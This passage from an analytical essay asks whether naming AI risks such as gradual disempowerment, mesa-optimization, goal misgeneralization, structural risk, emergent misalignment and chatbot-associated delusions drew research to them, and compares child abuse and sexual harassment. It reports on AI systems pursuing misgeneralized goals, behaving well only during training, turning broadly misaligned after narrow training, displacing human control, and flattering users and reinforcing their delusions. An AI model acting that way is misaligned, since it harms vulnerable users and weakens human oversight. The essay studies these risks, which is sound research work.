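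Another participant used an argument by Christiano to suggest that the damage would be limited. If a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the distant future, while people hold 99% and spend a tenth of it that way, the AI gets 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9% of the influence. That is far more than its share of the resources, but people lose the difference only once and keep the rest. People who refuse to listen to AI advice might also lose influence, while those who listen keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future could fall a hundredfold, and the participant noted that people disagree about how upset to be about this.

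Duvenaud argues that even if every AI did exactly what its operators asked, people could become economically obsolete and politically marginal, and machines communicating with one another could increasingly shape culture. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz adds that many owners will choose to stop giving instructions, because a system that acts on its own is more efficient.

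These replies show how people could lose control even if alignment succeeds, but they do not show that this is likely. One critic in the thread wanted a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than with shareholders or dictators. The critic asked, for instance, why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods. Another participant put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy at about 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10% once safeguards were in place. The 40% estimate, though, combines the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear with the one that Greenblatt fears.

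If Greenblatt is right, the small amount of work before 2025 was not neglect, because researchers who wanted to prevent the problem were already working on its solution. His explanation also fits what happened afterwards, since he was still as sceptical once the problem had a new name and a long paper. But it covers only people who knew the argument. Most economists and political scientists had never read these threads, so Christiano and Kosoy cannot have persuaded them to stay away.

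### A problem with no obvious next step

People may also have avoided the problem because they didn't know how to work on it. The researcher who heard Brandon's arguments could not refute them, but had many ideas about technical alignment and none about this problem. Another reader of Kulveit's post thought most people knowingly passed over the threat because other threats seemed more real and more "shovel-ready".

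Kulveit and colleagues admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Mowshowitz, who agreed with them about the danger, criticized most of their proposed remedies. Requiring a person to approve important decisions will achieve little if that person knows the AI decides better and expects to be replaced for disagreeing with it. Banning AI systems from owning property will fail if people agree to hold it for them. Measuring human influence might reveal that it is falling, but people would still need to know how to respond.

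Critch had run into the same difficulty. Some people told him the problem made no sense to them because they could not see his solution. He was unsure how to reply, but pointed out that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. He believed the problem was tractable, but did not expect to convince his readers of that in that post. He also thought the problem required technical knowledge of both existential risk from AI and processes that continue no matter who carries them out, and that few researchers who thought technically about the first did so about the second.

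If a lack of methods held people back, work should have begun when someone found a method or a source of data, whatever the problem was called. Some of the research fits this explanation. Sharma and colleagues needed records of conversations between people and a chatbot on a scale that did not exist when Alexander wrote about the ascended economy. The formal models fit less well, because their tools were already available. The measure of empowerment that Yang and colleagues used dates from 2005, and the social choice theory that the RAND researchers used is older. Someone could have built similar models ten years earlier by connecting these tools to the worry. A shared name might have helped someone make that connection, but so could a conversation with the right colleague.

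The difficulty also remained after the risk was named. In June 2026 Fujimoto and Benz still expected gradual disempowerment to be hard to prevent, because people may not notice small losses of control until they have lost their authority. The research priorities they took from the 2025 paper include distinguishing useful AI help from harmful displacement and finding the point beyond which people can no longer recover their influence. They suggested that methods like time series forecasting might give early warning, but only once the concept is clearer.

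Several readers of Kulveit's post thought more detail would help. One wanted people who said "the state will handle it" to work through what the state might look like in five years. Another proposed a diagram of causes and effects, so that critics could point to a missing arrow. A third had written a detailed scenario but thought there was only a 0.1% chance of anything even roughly like it happening. Detailed scenarios generally have this problem, because each added detail makes them easier to discuss but less likely to come true.

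A problem can look intractable from outside when nobody has yet tried to build methods for it. The first few researchers would have to try before anyone could tell whether it is.

### Turning away from the problem

Kulveit thought many people understood the argument and avoided it. His post describes several ways they did this, starting with what he calls "shell games". Someone who hears that automation will weaken people economically replies that the state will redistribute the money. When told that a state may stop responding to its citizens once it no longer needs their work or taxes, the same person says that democratic culture will prevent this. If culture is also at risk, the person suggests that the economy or the government might provide a solution. Each reply is reasonable, but all three systems weaken at once as they stop depending on people. Kulveit found this habit especially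 common among specialists in one system, who could each leave the problem to another field.

Kulveit calls another reaction "the flinch". A researcher agrees that AI could make people less important to the economy, then wants to discuss whether machines will outcompete people at giving massages rather than what this means for the state. Others decide that they are hearing a familiar story, such as Christiano's, and don't consider it further. Alignment researchers often told him that either aligned AI would solve the problem later or everyone was doomed anyway. He answered that the AI would not belong to "you, personally". A powerful company or government would probably have built it, after years of weaker AI changing that institution's incentives.

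Kulveit suspected incentives explained some of this pattern. AI companies built their plans around technical dangers, and it is unclear how those plans would help if people lost influence in other ways. His example was "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It discusses progress in biology in some detail but says only that society will need a conversation about how to organise the economy. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists outside the companies took the problem seriously, and he thought it was hard to persuade funders to support work across so many disciplines.

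Readers offered simpler explanations. One told Kulveit that most people "just think you're wrong upon hearing a short summary". This reader had stopped after the paper's summary because the scenario seemed unlikely; they expected power to become more concentrated and AI to advance faster than the paper assumed. Kulveit replied that he was describing people who did discuss the argument, not people who ignored it, and that people in other settings reacted differently. He also wrote near the end of the post that he didn't know what was really going on.

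The best evidence for avoidance comes from the researcher with no ideas about what to do, who noticed an impulse to dismiss the problem and so justify continuing with easier work. This is only one person's account, but people rarely admit to such a motive. The researcher also thought staying in technical alignment was right because the work was going well. An outside observer could not have told whether this was avoidance or a sensible choice, and the researcher seems to have thought it was partly each.

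Incentives alone don't seem to explain the pattern, because some people at AI companies have raised the subject anyway. A senior employee at a large technology company, whose job depended on AI, sent one reader a link to the paper's website with a message suggesting that everyone was doomed. Anthropic also published Sharma and colleagues' study of its own product, although a company can do more about a chatbot's conversations than about the future of the economy.

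A new name could reduce one form of avoidance by making it harder to mistake the problem for a more familiar one. Kulveit still encountered this mistake after the paper came out, though that was too soon for most people to have learned the term. A name would do little about shell games, because a specialist can use the term "gradual disempowerment" and still expect another field to prevent it.

### More capable AI

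AI itself changed during these years. In 2016 a reader of "Ascended Economy?" had to imagine software that could run a company. By 2025 people were giving AI agents tasks with little supervision, and handing decisions to AI had become an ordinary business choice. More people might have started to worry about where this would lead, whatever the risk was called.

Mowshowitz's response to the paper shows how closely the two developments overlapped. R1, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, had come out the same month, and he thought its release might already have left humanity with no escape it would be willing to take. He also quoted the researcher known as davidad, who thought an irreversible loss of control might be one to five years away, although extinction would probably take ten to twenty. Unlike Bostrom's readers in 2002, people who believed this had an urgent reason to study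 the problem.

If AI progress caused the growth, interest in related worries should have risen at about the same time, including worries that nobody had renamed. One reader of Kulveit's post said that many people on Twitter now seemed to have a theory of what AI would do to civilisation. That fits this explanation, but it also means that people's attention was split among more theories.

AI progress does not explain why people settled on this term rather than "industrial dehumanization", but it does affect whether the risk was neglected at all. If the danger was remote in 2010, a small amount of work may have been about right then, and the same amount in 2024 could have been far too little.

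### A paper instead of blog posts

The 2025 paper may have succeeded because people trusted its form and its authors. People with little time need some way to choose what to read, and one reader of Kulveit's post thought most research of this sort was very bad. That reader predicted that making the arguments 50% better would win few new supporters, while a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would suddenly convince many.

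Kulveit objected that the introduction took ten minutes to read and didn't need much effort. The reader, who knew the authors and much of the related research, had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still not found it easy. Someone without that background would have even more reason to rely on the authors' reputations. An academic conference included the position paper by Kulveit and colleagues in July 2025, which gave some extra reassurance, but the term was already spreading by then.

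Mowshowitz hoped that a more credible version would do better, but it did so only partly. The paper drew a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen, perhaps because it was more credible, but Mowshowitz thought Cowen had misunderstood the argument. Cowen seemed to assume that people would own and therefore control every AI, and that any threat must come from AI systems working together. Neither assumption is in the paper.

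Authority cannot explain the whole pattern, because well-known researchers, including Bostrom and Hendrycks, had written earlier accounts. Critch wrote *TASRA* with Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers in AI, and none of its terms for the problem caught on. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, differed from *TASRA* because it was entirely about slow loss of control and used the problem's name as its title.

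Authority may also attract readers who do not go on to research the problem. One commenter described two stages of disappointment for people with new ideas. They first blame critics who have not read the work, then find that readers who agreed with it have no time to act on it. The commenter suggested that authors should explain both why the idea is right and why a particular kind of reader should set aside their present work for a while. A list of research proposals, like the one in the 2025 paper, partly does this.

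### How much room this leaves for the name

Several of these explanations could be true together with the naming hypothesis. Growing interest might produce a name, which then makes interest grow faster. AI progress and respected authors might each account for part of the increase in work, and the name for the rest. Suppose the number of people working on slow loss of control had risen from 10 to 40. If AI progress had doubled the number and the paper's authority had doubled it again, those two factors would explain the whole increase. If each had raised it by only 50%, they would explain a rise to between 22 and 23, and the name could have contributed to the rest. The effects may also depend on each other, since a respected person's recommendation spreads further if it includes a term that others can repeat.

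Reverse causation, AI progress and authority each rule out the causal version of the hypothesis only if the work would have grown just as much without the name. Selection does not rule out any version, because names could still help even if the correlation between names and work exaggerates how much, but the correlation cannot then be used as proof. Avoidance is compatible with the hypothesis where people mistake the problem for something familiar, but counts against it where they understand the problem and prefer not to think about it.

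Considered judgement and intractability conflict with the strong version, at least for slow loss of control. If alignment would have solved the problem, or if nobody could have made progress on it, then it was not neglected before 2025, however few people worked on it. The causal version could still be true, but then the name would have drawn researchers away from problems where they could have done more good.

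## Other AI risks as test cases

Slow loss of human control got a name, a long paper and a group of committed authors all at once. Most other AI risks got them at different times or never got all three. That makes them useful comparisons, and several count against the naming hypothesis.

### Mesa-optimization and the name it replaced

Developers train an AI system by searching through many possible versions of it and keeping those that score well. The version they end up with may pursue a different goal from the one they were training it for. LessWrong's reference page *Mesa-Optimization* traces a similar idea to a 2003 mailing-list discussion that included Wei Dai. Eliezer Yudkowsky later named it in an article for the reference site Arbital, "probably in 2016".

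The risk was called "optimization daemons", and Arbital's page of that title explains it through evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that left more descendants, and in one case it produced brains, which have goals of their own. Those goals reliably led to more descendants until people began to build on one another's ideas. In Yudkowsky's terms, humans are daemons of natural selection, and a powerful AI that heavily optimised one of its own parts might create a daemon in the same way.

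Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) renamed the problem "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching. A neural network could be an optimizer, and its objective may then differ from the one its developers trained it on. Closing that gap is the "inner alignment" problem. "Outer alignment" means getting the training objective to match what the developers want.

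One example is an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. Its developers then put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may go to a blue door or to a red object, and the developers can't tell which from its perfect training record.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues said they hoped "mesa-optimization" would replace "optimization daemons", a term they thought could mislead, partly because it made the system sound human. It did, and LessWrong now lists "optimization daemons" as a previous name for the concept. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, still presents mesa-optimization as a fundamental problem for alignment.

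This is weaker evidence that a better name helps than it first appears, because two other things also changed between 2016 and 2019. Yudkowsky had written a few paragraphs, whereas the 2019 paper had definitions, an analysis of when mesa-optimizers are likely to appear, a section on systems that deliberately behave well during training, and a glossary. The problem had also become easier to believe in. Yudkowsky thought the optimization in all existing systems seemed too weak to create daemons, which implied that there was still time. Hubinger and colleagues could point to experiments in which neural networks had learned to run optimization algorithms. The comparison is also between two names, so it is little evidence about risks with no name.

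The new name was not especially clear either. The 2019 paper warned readers that a mesa-optimizer is not a separate agent living inside the network, which is what "daemon" suggests. Hubinger later wrote *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which called an agent "capability robust" if it performs well on its apparent objective in new situations. One reader found this confusing because they could not tell what counted as "well". By 2021 some researchers framed inner alignment as a mismatch between two objectives, and others framed it as a failure to generalise.

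The meaning of "inner alignment" has kept changing as the term has spread, as happened with "loss of control". Hubinger and colleagues describe inner alignment as the task of closing the gap between the objective a system is trained on and the objective it learns, and say the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers are "very poorly understood". *Institutional AI* describes it as the difficulty of knowing which of the two objectives a system is pursuing, and calls mesa-optimization "likely" in capable systems.

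### Experiments before the name settled

For about two years after the 2019 paper, alignment researchers often discussed the inner alignment problem but had no experiment that demonstrated it. A group at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, set out to produce one. They posted a paper in May 2021 and announced it on LessWrong on 23 June, in a post called *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). "Objective robustness failure" was their term for what is now called "goal misgeneralization".

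The paper is now known as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earns points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged every obstacle and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.

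These failures are more worrying than ordinary incompetence because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm than one that gets stuck in a corner.

The new name came from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. Langosco and colleagues adopted it in the version of their paper they presented at a 2022 conference, and explained in a footnote that they had previously used "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah had advised them on the original experiments, so the two groups were already connected before they shared a term.

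The first experiments therefore came about a year before the name settled, so researchers did not need an agreed name to start. This does not show that names were useless, because the problem already had some. Two of the test environments came from people thinking about mesa-optimization. Matthew Barnett proposed one in 2019, in a post about showing "mesa misalignment" in a simple environment, and Hubinger suggested the modified maze in 2020. This is the clearest path from a label to research of all the cases here. However, the red doors in the 2019 paper are nearly an experimental design, and they might have prompted the same work under any name.

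The new term, goal misgeneralization, also changed what researchers could study. To show mesa-optimization, they would have to find a search process inside the network, which is hard. Shah and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. It occurs when a system could do what its designers want in a new situation but instead behaves as if it had some other goal.

One of their examples involves Gopher, a large language model. They showed it ten sample conversations in which a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the model asked for each unknown before answering. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It could do the sum, but it had apparently learned to ask at least one question first. In another example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the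 researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and losing points. Neither example would count as mesa-optimization without evidence about the system's internal workings.

Later researchers have worked on remedies under the settled name. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average score with training for the smallest worst-case regret, where regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own. Suppose the coin is at the end of 999 levels out of 1,000, and an agent always runs to the end and ignores the coin. It averages 9.99 points out of 10, so training for the best average barely distinguishes it from an agent that pursues the coin. But its regret on the one unusual level is 10, the worst possible, so training that minimises the largest regret would reject it.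 The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training for the best average but not for the smallest worst-case regret. In simulated grid worlds, the existing regret-based methods did better than the standard one, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

Langosco and colleagues changed the title of their May 2021 paper, which now has "goal misgeneralization" on its first page. A study that dated the name by paper titles and posting dates would place it more than a year too early and wrongly suggest that the first experiments came after it.

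The researchers seem to have relied more on the demonstration than on the term. They hoped their examples would do for inner alignment what a clip from the boat-racing game CoastRunners had done for outer alignment. In that clip, an AI scores points by driving in circles and never finishes the race. Neel Nanda, another alignment researcher, liked the "cute videos" of their agents and suggested making shorter clips that people could easily share.

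### Structural risk

Four months before Hubinger and colleagues published their paper, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced another term, "structural perspective", in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody does harm on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division leaves out harms that arise because a technology changes people's incentives, and proposed adding the structural perspective to cover them.

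One illustration is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that European armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to start the First World War and widen it, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. In a more recent example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for the car to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

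The food wholesalers' predicament is a structural risk in this sense, because no one misused the AI systems and none of them malfunctioned. It also meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, which is whether the danger would remain if any one person or firm had acted differently. So the name "structural risk", which covered slow loss of control, was available almost six years before "gradual disempowerment", and one of the people who proposed it was a leading researcher in AI governance.

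The term did get some use. A widely used introductory course on AI safety included the article. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* added examples and connected the idea to Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes. Other researchers later proposed a classification of structural risks and an agenda for simulating them. Nobody has established that this is little work for such a large category, and much of the relevant research goes by other names. People who study whether AI could make nuclear deterrence less stable are working on one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples, and they don't need the word "structural" to do it. Dafoe later co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

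If the name "structural risk" did fail to bring researchers together into a field, its breadth is a likely reason. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that nearly any risk has some structural causes, so a category of risks where such causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. One forum writer who had used the three-part division later decided that it mostly added confusion. The writer thought that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or bad incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. Another reader noted that specialists in system safety already called such risks "systemic".

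Zwetsloot and Dafoe also listed questions to ask about any risk, such as whether AI makes a competition look more like winner-take-all. They wanted historians and social scientists to work on these questions and acknowledged that answering them would be hard. A student who read the mesa-optimization paper in the same year could build a maze with red doors, while one who read about structural risk would have had to choose an industry or weapon to study and then find a method. The two terms appeared within months of each other, when interest in AI was the same for both, so what a newcomer could do next seems to explain their different histories better than the wording does.

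### Emergent misalignment

Sometimes researchers report a result and name it at the same time. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to behave badly in one narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They called this "emergent misalignment". The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and according to Nature Asia's summary, the effect occurred in several leading models, including GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the training reinforces bad behaviour in general, but how it spreads from one task to another remains unclear.

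Follow-up work has addressed that open question. For example, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why a model gives alarming answers to some questions and normal answers to others after narrow training. They varied the training schedule, hoping to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong example. Before the narrow training, they also recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question. From these recordings they could predict, to some extent, how misaligned its answer would be after the training.

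The name "emergent misalignment" seems to have added little. The result surprised people and nobody could fully explain it, and scientists often study results for those reasons. Anyone with access to a suitable model could also try a version of the experiment. Readers can learn what happened and why it matters from the title of the *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which doesn't use the name.

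The name "emergent misalignment" may still have saved later researchers some effort, since it is shorter than a description of the effect and easier to search for. But the naming hypothesis is about work that would not have happened without the name. Nobody was neglecting this effect in any useful sense before 2025, because hardly anyone suspected it existed.

### Chatbots and delusions

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* warning that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had tried chatbots himself, and in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* he calls the worry a "gut feeling". *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises the reasoning. A chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and this conflict could unsettle a vulnerable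 person, especially if the chatbot goes along with strange ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, and Østergaard gave imaginary examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

The editorial clearly described a risk from a product that already had around 100 million monthly users, and it appeared in a journal that specialists read. Few people paid attention for almost two years. According to Dolan, its monthly views rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025.

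The editorial did not change between May and June, so something else must have caused this thirteenfold rise. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and critics said the new version flattered users and echoed their beliefs. Newspapers were also reporting cases such as that of Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he was a soul sent into a false system to wake others, and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. At one point he was talking to it for up to 16 hours a day.

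The name "AI psychosis" spread during the same period and may have brought some of the readers. But it seems to have been a by-product of the news, and specialists have been wary of it. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses the term only as a descriptive label, not as a proposed diagnosis. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, prefer "AI-associated delusions". They suggest that three chatbot behaviors may reinforce one another: copying the user's language, producing highly personal content, and agreeing without checking the facts.

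Research on AI psychosis grew less impressively than the headlines about it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. More data has come from Østergaard's group, which screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the group found several cases in which chatbots appeared to have done harm, mainly by making delusions worse. Another editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, discusses whether chatbots might also trigger mania.

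It is less obvious than it now looks that the risk was neglected before 2025. Psychiatrists hear many speculative warnings about new technology and could reasonably have waited for a real patient. But some of the research did not require one. In the only article in the scoping review that wasn't conceptual, Yeung and colleagues simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several chatbots, then scored the replies. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, particularly when the user only hinted at them. Somebody could have run a version of that test in 2023, and companies might have learned of the problem earlier. A good name or a single well-documented case might have brought the idea to someone able to run the test. When cases did appear, they were enough to start the research while researchers still disagreed about what to call the problem.

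### Four problems from Wei Dai's list

*Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which Wei Dai posted by 10 November 2025, lists the manipulation of humans by AI, whether intentional or not. The chatbot cases brought that problem to public attention independently of the list. Most of the other items are more obscure, so they are a better source of problems that did not catch on. A reader asked Dai whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment, had made progress on them. Dai answered that not a lot came to mind.

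Updateless decision theory has a name, and it falls within one of the two areas where Dai recalled some outside work. Researchers associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering, had worked on decision theory and on "acausal trade", a kind of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate. Dai had mostly moved on to other topics by then and was unsure how much of their work counted as progress.

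The other area, which had no name, consists of Dai's objections to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training method proposed by Paul Christiano. In IDA, a person works with several copies of an AI system, developers train a new system to imitate what the group can do together, and the process repeats with the new system. Dai had made the objections in "many scattered comments", which a keyword search would be unlikely to find. Christiano still acknowledged some of them and proposed solutions, although these did not convince Dai. A name was unnecessary because Christiano, who had the most reason to respond, was already reading the comments.

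"Beyond astronomical waste" is a memorable phrase, at least for people who know Bostrom's argument that humanity wastes an astronomical amount of potential every year it delays settling space. Dai uses it for the possibility that people could influence universes vastly larger than our own, but mentions no outside work on the subject. One reader offered a reason, calling such problems "super-esoteric" and arguing that nobody needs to solve them before building an aligned AI. If that is right, it is sensible to leave the problem alone, and a better name would only waste researchers' time by attracting them to it.

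The last of the four, the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty, has a description but no name. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet, such as a distant digit of π. For example, one AI might offer another a share of resources that will exist only if a certain digit is even. If it is the millionth digit, the second AI can calculate it and may find there is nothing to bargain over. If calculating the digit would take about 10⁴³ operations, both may prefer to agree in advance on who gets what in either case. If no one could ever calculate it, they may treat even and odd as equally likely and split everything.

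A reader worked through these examples in a comment, hoping to show that AIs could avoid the problem by refusing to bargain over conditions that are hard to check. Dai recalled no outside research on this item either.

Of these four problems, one with a name and one without received some outside work, while the other two, again one named and one unnamed, received none. Dai would not necessarily count the lack of outside work as a failure, because the main aim was to make leaders aware of such problems. By that measure, Dai thought the main weakness of the effort so far was its limited reach beyond LessWrong.

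A sceptical reader argued that the longer a problem goes without anyone producing a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is to be harmless. To change the reader's mind, Dai would need an example of a problem that once seemed esoteric and later acquired a compelling story, and the reader could not think of many. Mesa-optimization is a reasonable candidate, since it went from a mailing list in 2003 to experiments in 2021. The argument also assumes that people have tried to produce such stories, which they may not have done for an obscure problem. The reader acknowledged this and suggested that researchers record how long they spend trying.

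### Names compared with work

The table sorts the cases by whether they had an established name and whether they led to further research. For some risks, the name or the amount of work changed over time, so the table lists those periods separately.

| | Further research | Little known research |
|---|---|---|
| **Established name** | Mesa-optimization; emergent misalignment; updateless decision theory | Optimization daemons; structural risk; beyond astronomical waste |
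| **No established name** | Goal misgeneralization in 2021; chatbots and delusions since 2025; objections to IDA | Chatbots and delusions before 2025; bargaining and logical uncertainty |

Research followed in three of the six cases with a name and three of the five without one. This comparison depends on judgements that could easily have gone the other way, so it doesn't show that names do nothing or do slight harm. If "objective robustness" counts as an established name in 2021, the figures become four out of seven with a name and two out of four without, and names appear to help slightly. Moving structural risk to the other group, which the evidence would also allow, makes names appear to help more.

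Sorting the cases more carefully would not fix this, because they were chosen to illustrate different patterns. Suppose there are 200 AI risks, half of them named, and researchers work on 60 of the named risks and 20 of the unnamed ones. Someone who picks three examples for each cell of the table will find work on half of their named examples and half of their unnamed ones. They would find the same if names had no effect or discouraged research.

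The cases are not independent either. Hubinger helped coin "mesa-optimization", proposed one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, and advised them on the experiments. Dai raised an early form of the same worry and later wrote the list that supplied four of the other entries. Much of the table therefore describes what happened to ideas within one small community, whose members could often get a problem noticed by telling each other about it.

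## What naming changed in other fields

Other fields offer two kinds of evidence that the AI cases lack. In some, a name spread long enough ago to see what people did over the following decades. In others, researchers have run experiments in which they randomly assigned who saw a name. Names appear to have large effects in the historical cases but mostly small ones in the experiments, partly because most of the experiments renamed something people already knew about.

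### Battered-child syndrome

Doctors described child abuse long before they agreed on what to call it. Braunold (2023), in *Why 1962 Matters in the History of Clinicians’ Responses*, traces the medical literature back to 1857, when the French forensic physician Ambroise Tardieu explained how common abuse was and how a doctor could recognise it. Other doctors ignored him. In 1946 the American radiologist John Caffey reported that some infants with bleeding around the brain also had several broken bones. He thought the injuries looked like the result of force, but left open whether anyone had abused the children. Paul Woolley and William Evans went further in 1955, linking such injuries to homes where at least one adult was neurotic or psychotic. They called these homes "injury-prone environments", which makes the injuries sound accidental.

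In 1962 C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues published "The Battered-Child Syndrome" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. At a meeting of the US Children's Bureau the same year, Kempe recommended laws requiring doctors to report suspected abuse. Four states passed such laws in 1963, and every state had one by 1967.

Kempe himself gave the name much of the credit. In 1971 he recalled that he had spent the ten years before 1962 talking about "child abuse, non-accidental, or inflicted injury" but that "few paid attention". This is direct testimony for the naming hypothesis, since the same man described the same problem with and without the new term. But the problem already had names. Kempe replaced these dull labels with a shocking one, and most people have since gone back to calling it "child abuse".

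The 1962 paper also contained evidence that Kempe's earlier talks may have lacked. He and his colleagues had surveyed hospitals across the country, and 71 of them reported a total of 302 cases in a year. Thirty-three of the children had died and 85 had permanent brain injuries. Kempe and his colleagues explained what doctors should look for, such as injuries that did not fit the parents' story, and insisted that doctors had a duty to act.

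Interest was also growing before the name was coined. Braunold cites a count of at least ten medical reports of inflicted injuries between 1956 and 1962, after only a handful in the preceding hundred years. Hektoen International (2022), a medical humanities journal, lists a 1953 paper on "unrecognized skeletal trauma in infants" by the radiologist Frederic Silverman, later one of Kempe's co-authors.

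The sociologist Stephen Pfohl asked in 1977 why radiologists had noticed child abuse before the doctors who treated the children. Radiologists worked from X-rays and not directly with families, so they did not have to accuse a parent they knew or worry about breaking a patient's confidence. They also had more to gain, because paediatric radiology had little prestige. Its members rarely made life-or-death decisions, and a deadly condition that showed up on X-rays made them important. Pfohl's account suggests that the word "syndrome" mattered as much as the word "battered", because it made abuse a medical condition for doctors to diagnose rather than a crime for the police to investigate. Crane, a historian who has compared Britain and America, notes that other accounts of the period also focus on these radiologists and the growth of their profession.

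Politicians had their own reasons to act. Nelson (1984), in *Making an Issue of Child Abuse*, used interviews and archives to follow the issue through newspapers, government agencies and legislatures. Hardly anyone would defend beating children, and a law that told doctors to report it cost a state very little. Pleck (1987), in *Pediatric Awakening*, adds that the laws usually passed after paediatricians had lobbied for them. But in 1964 the American Medical Association objected to placing the main burden of protecting children on health professionals. It supported compulsory reporting only a year later, when bills limited doctors' legal liability.

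Expensive measures took much longer. Braunold writes that Vincent De Francis, another early campaigner, complained in 1967 that no state or community had a child protection service large enough for the cases people reported. In 1973 Senator Walter Mondale could not find one federal official working on the problem full time. Congress authorised federal money for it in 1974, twelve years after Kempe's paper.

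Britain is a rough comparison. By 1963, British doctors were writing about the "battered baby syndrome", so they had nearly the same name as American doctors and the same kind of X-rays. But Parliament did not pass reporting laws like the American ones, and abuse became a major public issue only after 1973, when seven-year-old Maria Colwell was killed by her stepfather. The name doesn't explain why the two countries responded so differently. Lobbying and the low cost of the American laws are more likely explanations.

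By 1980 the number of child abuse cases reported in America had passed one million. Some of that growth may have come from professionals classifying injuries differently. Gelles (1975) argued in *Social Construction of Child Abuse* that abuse is partly a product of labelling by the people whose job is to identify it. If so, a rise in reports partly measures how readily they use the label, just as a count of papers on a newly named AI risk partly measures how much existing work has been relabelled.

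### Sexual harassment

The term "sexual harassment" is usually traced to a small group of women in Ithaca, New York, in 1975. One of them, Carmita Wood, had left her job at Cornell University after eight years because, by her account, a well-known physicist kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits and had to state why she had left, she could not find words for it. She answered that her reasons were personal, and the state turned her down. Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who taught at Cornell, and to other campaigners. They planned a public meeting where women could speak about such treatment. For the posters, they considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job" before somebody suggested "harassment".

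The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this a standard example in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She argues that the lack of a shared concept can be an injustice, which she calls "hermeneutical injustice", after the Greek word for interpretation. Neither Wood nor the physicist had a proper concept of what he was doing, but the gap harmed only Wood, because she needed to explain what was happening and he didn't. Such a gap can also be bad luck, as when people can't explain what is wrong with them because doctors haven't yet identified their disease. Fricker thinks Wood's case was an injustice because women had little part in law, journalism, politics and the other professions that shape shared concepts, and this lack of power helped create the gap.

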